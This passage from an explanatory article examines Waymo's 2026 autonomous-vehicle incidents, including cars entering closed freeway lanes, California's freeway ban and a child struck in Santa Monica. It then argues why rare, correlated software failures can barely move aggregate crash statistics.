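The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. During a break, officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back from a hazard or work crew. The Waymo moved onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, and video of the encounter spread widely.

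Waymo had also updated its software on November 6 to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban became public on November 17. Waymo then withdrew driverless freeway service from all five US areas that had it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

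Waymo filed the second freeway recall on November 19. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent fix. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". California has set no date for lifting the ban. It first wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

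The absence of collisions is some evidence that the cars were still detecting people and equipment inside the closures. But the safety margin is thin at freeway speed. A car traveling at 65 mph needs about 75 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², and a worker who steps out from behind a parked truck may be much closer than that.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Claims Journal reports that both NHTSA and NTSB opened investigations.

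A car could obey the speed limit in a school zone, detect a child at once and still hit them. These limits are commonly 15 to 25 mph, but by the earlier calculation, a car can be sure of avoiding a child who runs out from behind a parked vehicle only at roughly 10 mph or less.

The crash has little effect on Waymo's statistics. If someone reported an injury, it is one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, over which human drivers would have had 93.

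### How both records can be true

Waymo's main comparisons count injuries and airbag deployments, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything adds miles to Waymo's total but no crash. The comparisons therefore show no error by the 24 cars that entered closed freeway areas in 2026.

Dangerous failures can have little effect on the average crash rate if the situations that cause them are rare enough. If the fleet met a confusing road closure once every million miles and mishandled one in five, it would have about 54 failures over 271 million miles. If one failure in 50 injured somebody, that would add about one injury crash to the 183 Waymo already has. The cars also avoid hundreds of ordinary crashes, such as the ones human drivers cause by running red lights or looking at phones.

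The failures repeat because every car runs nearly the same software. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may read them correctly, but seven Waymos that reach similar cones on the same day are likely to make similar choices. Of the 13 cars that entered closures in the spring, 12 did so on two days. Shared software also makes the confidence intervals less dependable, because they assume that crashes are independent, and a faulty update could cause several before anyone withdrew it.

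A fix can reach every car just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining millions of drivers. But the school-bus and freeway cases show how hard it is to confirm a fix for a rare situation. After the June update, cars drove on freeways for more than three months before the incidents listed in the November recall. A quiet summer was not enough to tell whether the software had improved or the cars had met fewer confusing closures.

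It is also unclear whether Waymo handles these situations worse than people do. Human drivers pass stopped school buses and crash into work zones too, and Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass buses before deciding on the December recall. A fair comparison would need the number of buses or closures each group encountered, which can't be determined from mileage alone.

Regulators have reason to act without that comparison, because a rare failure can be very severe. A car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. Waymo counts serious crashes rather than casualties, so such a crash would raise its total from 3 to 4 and lower its reported reduction from 95% to 93%.
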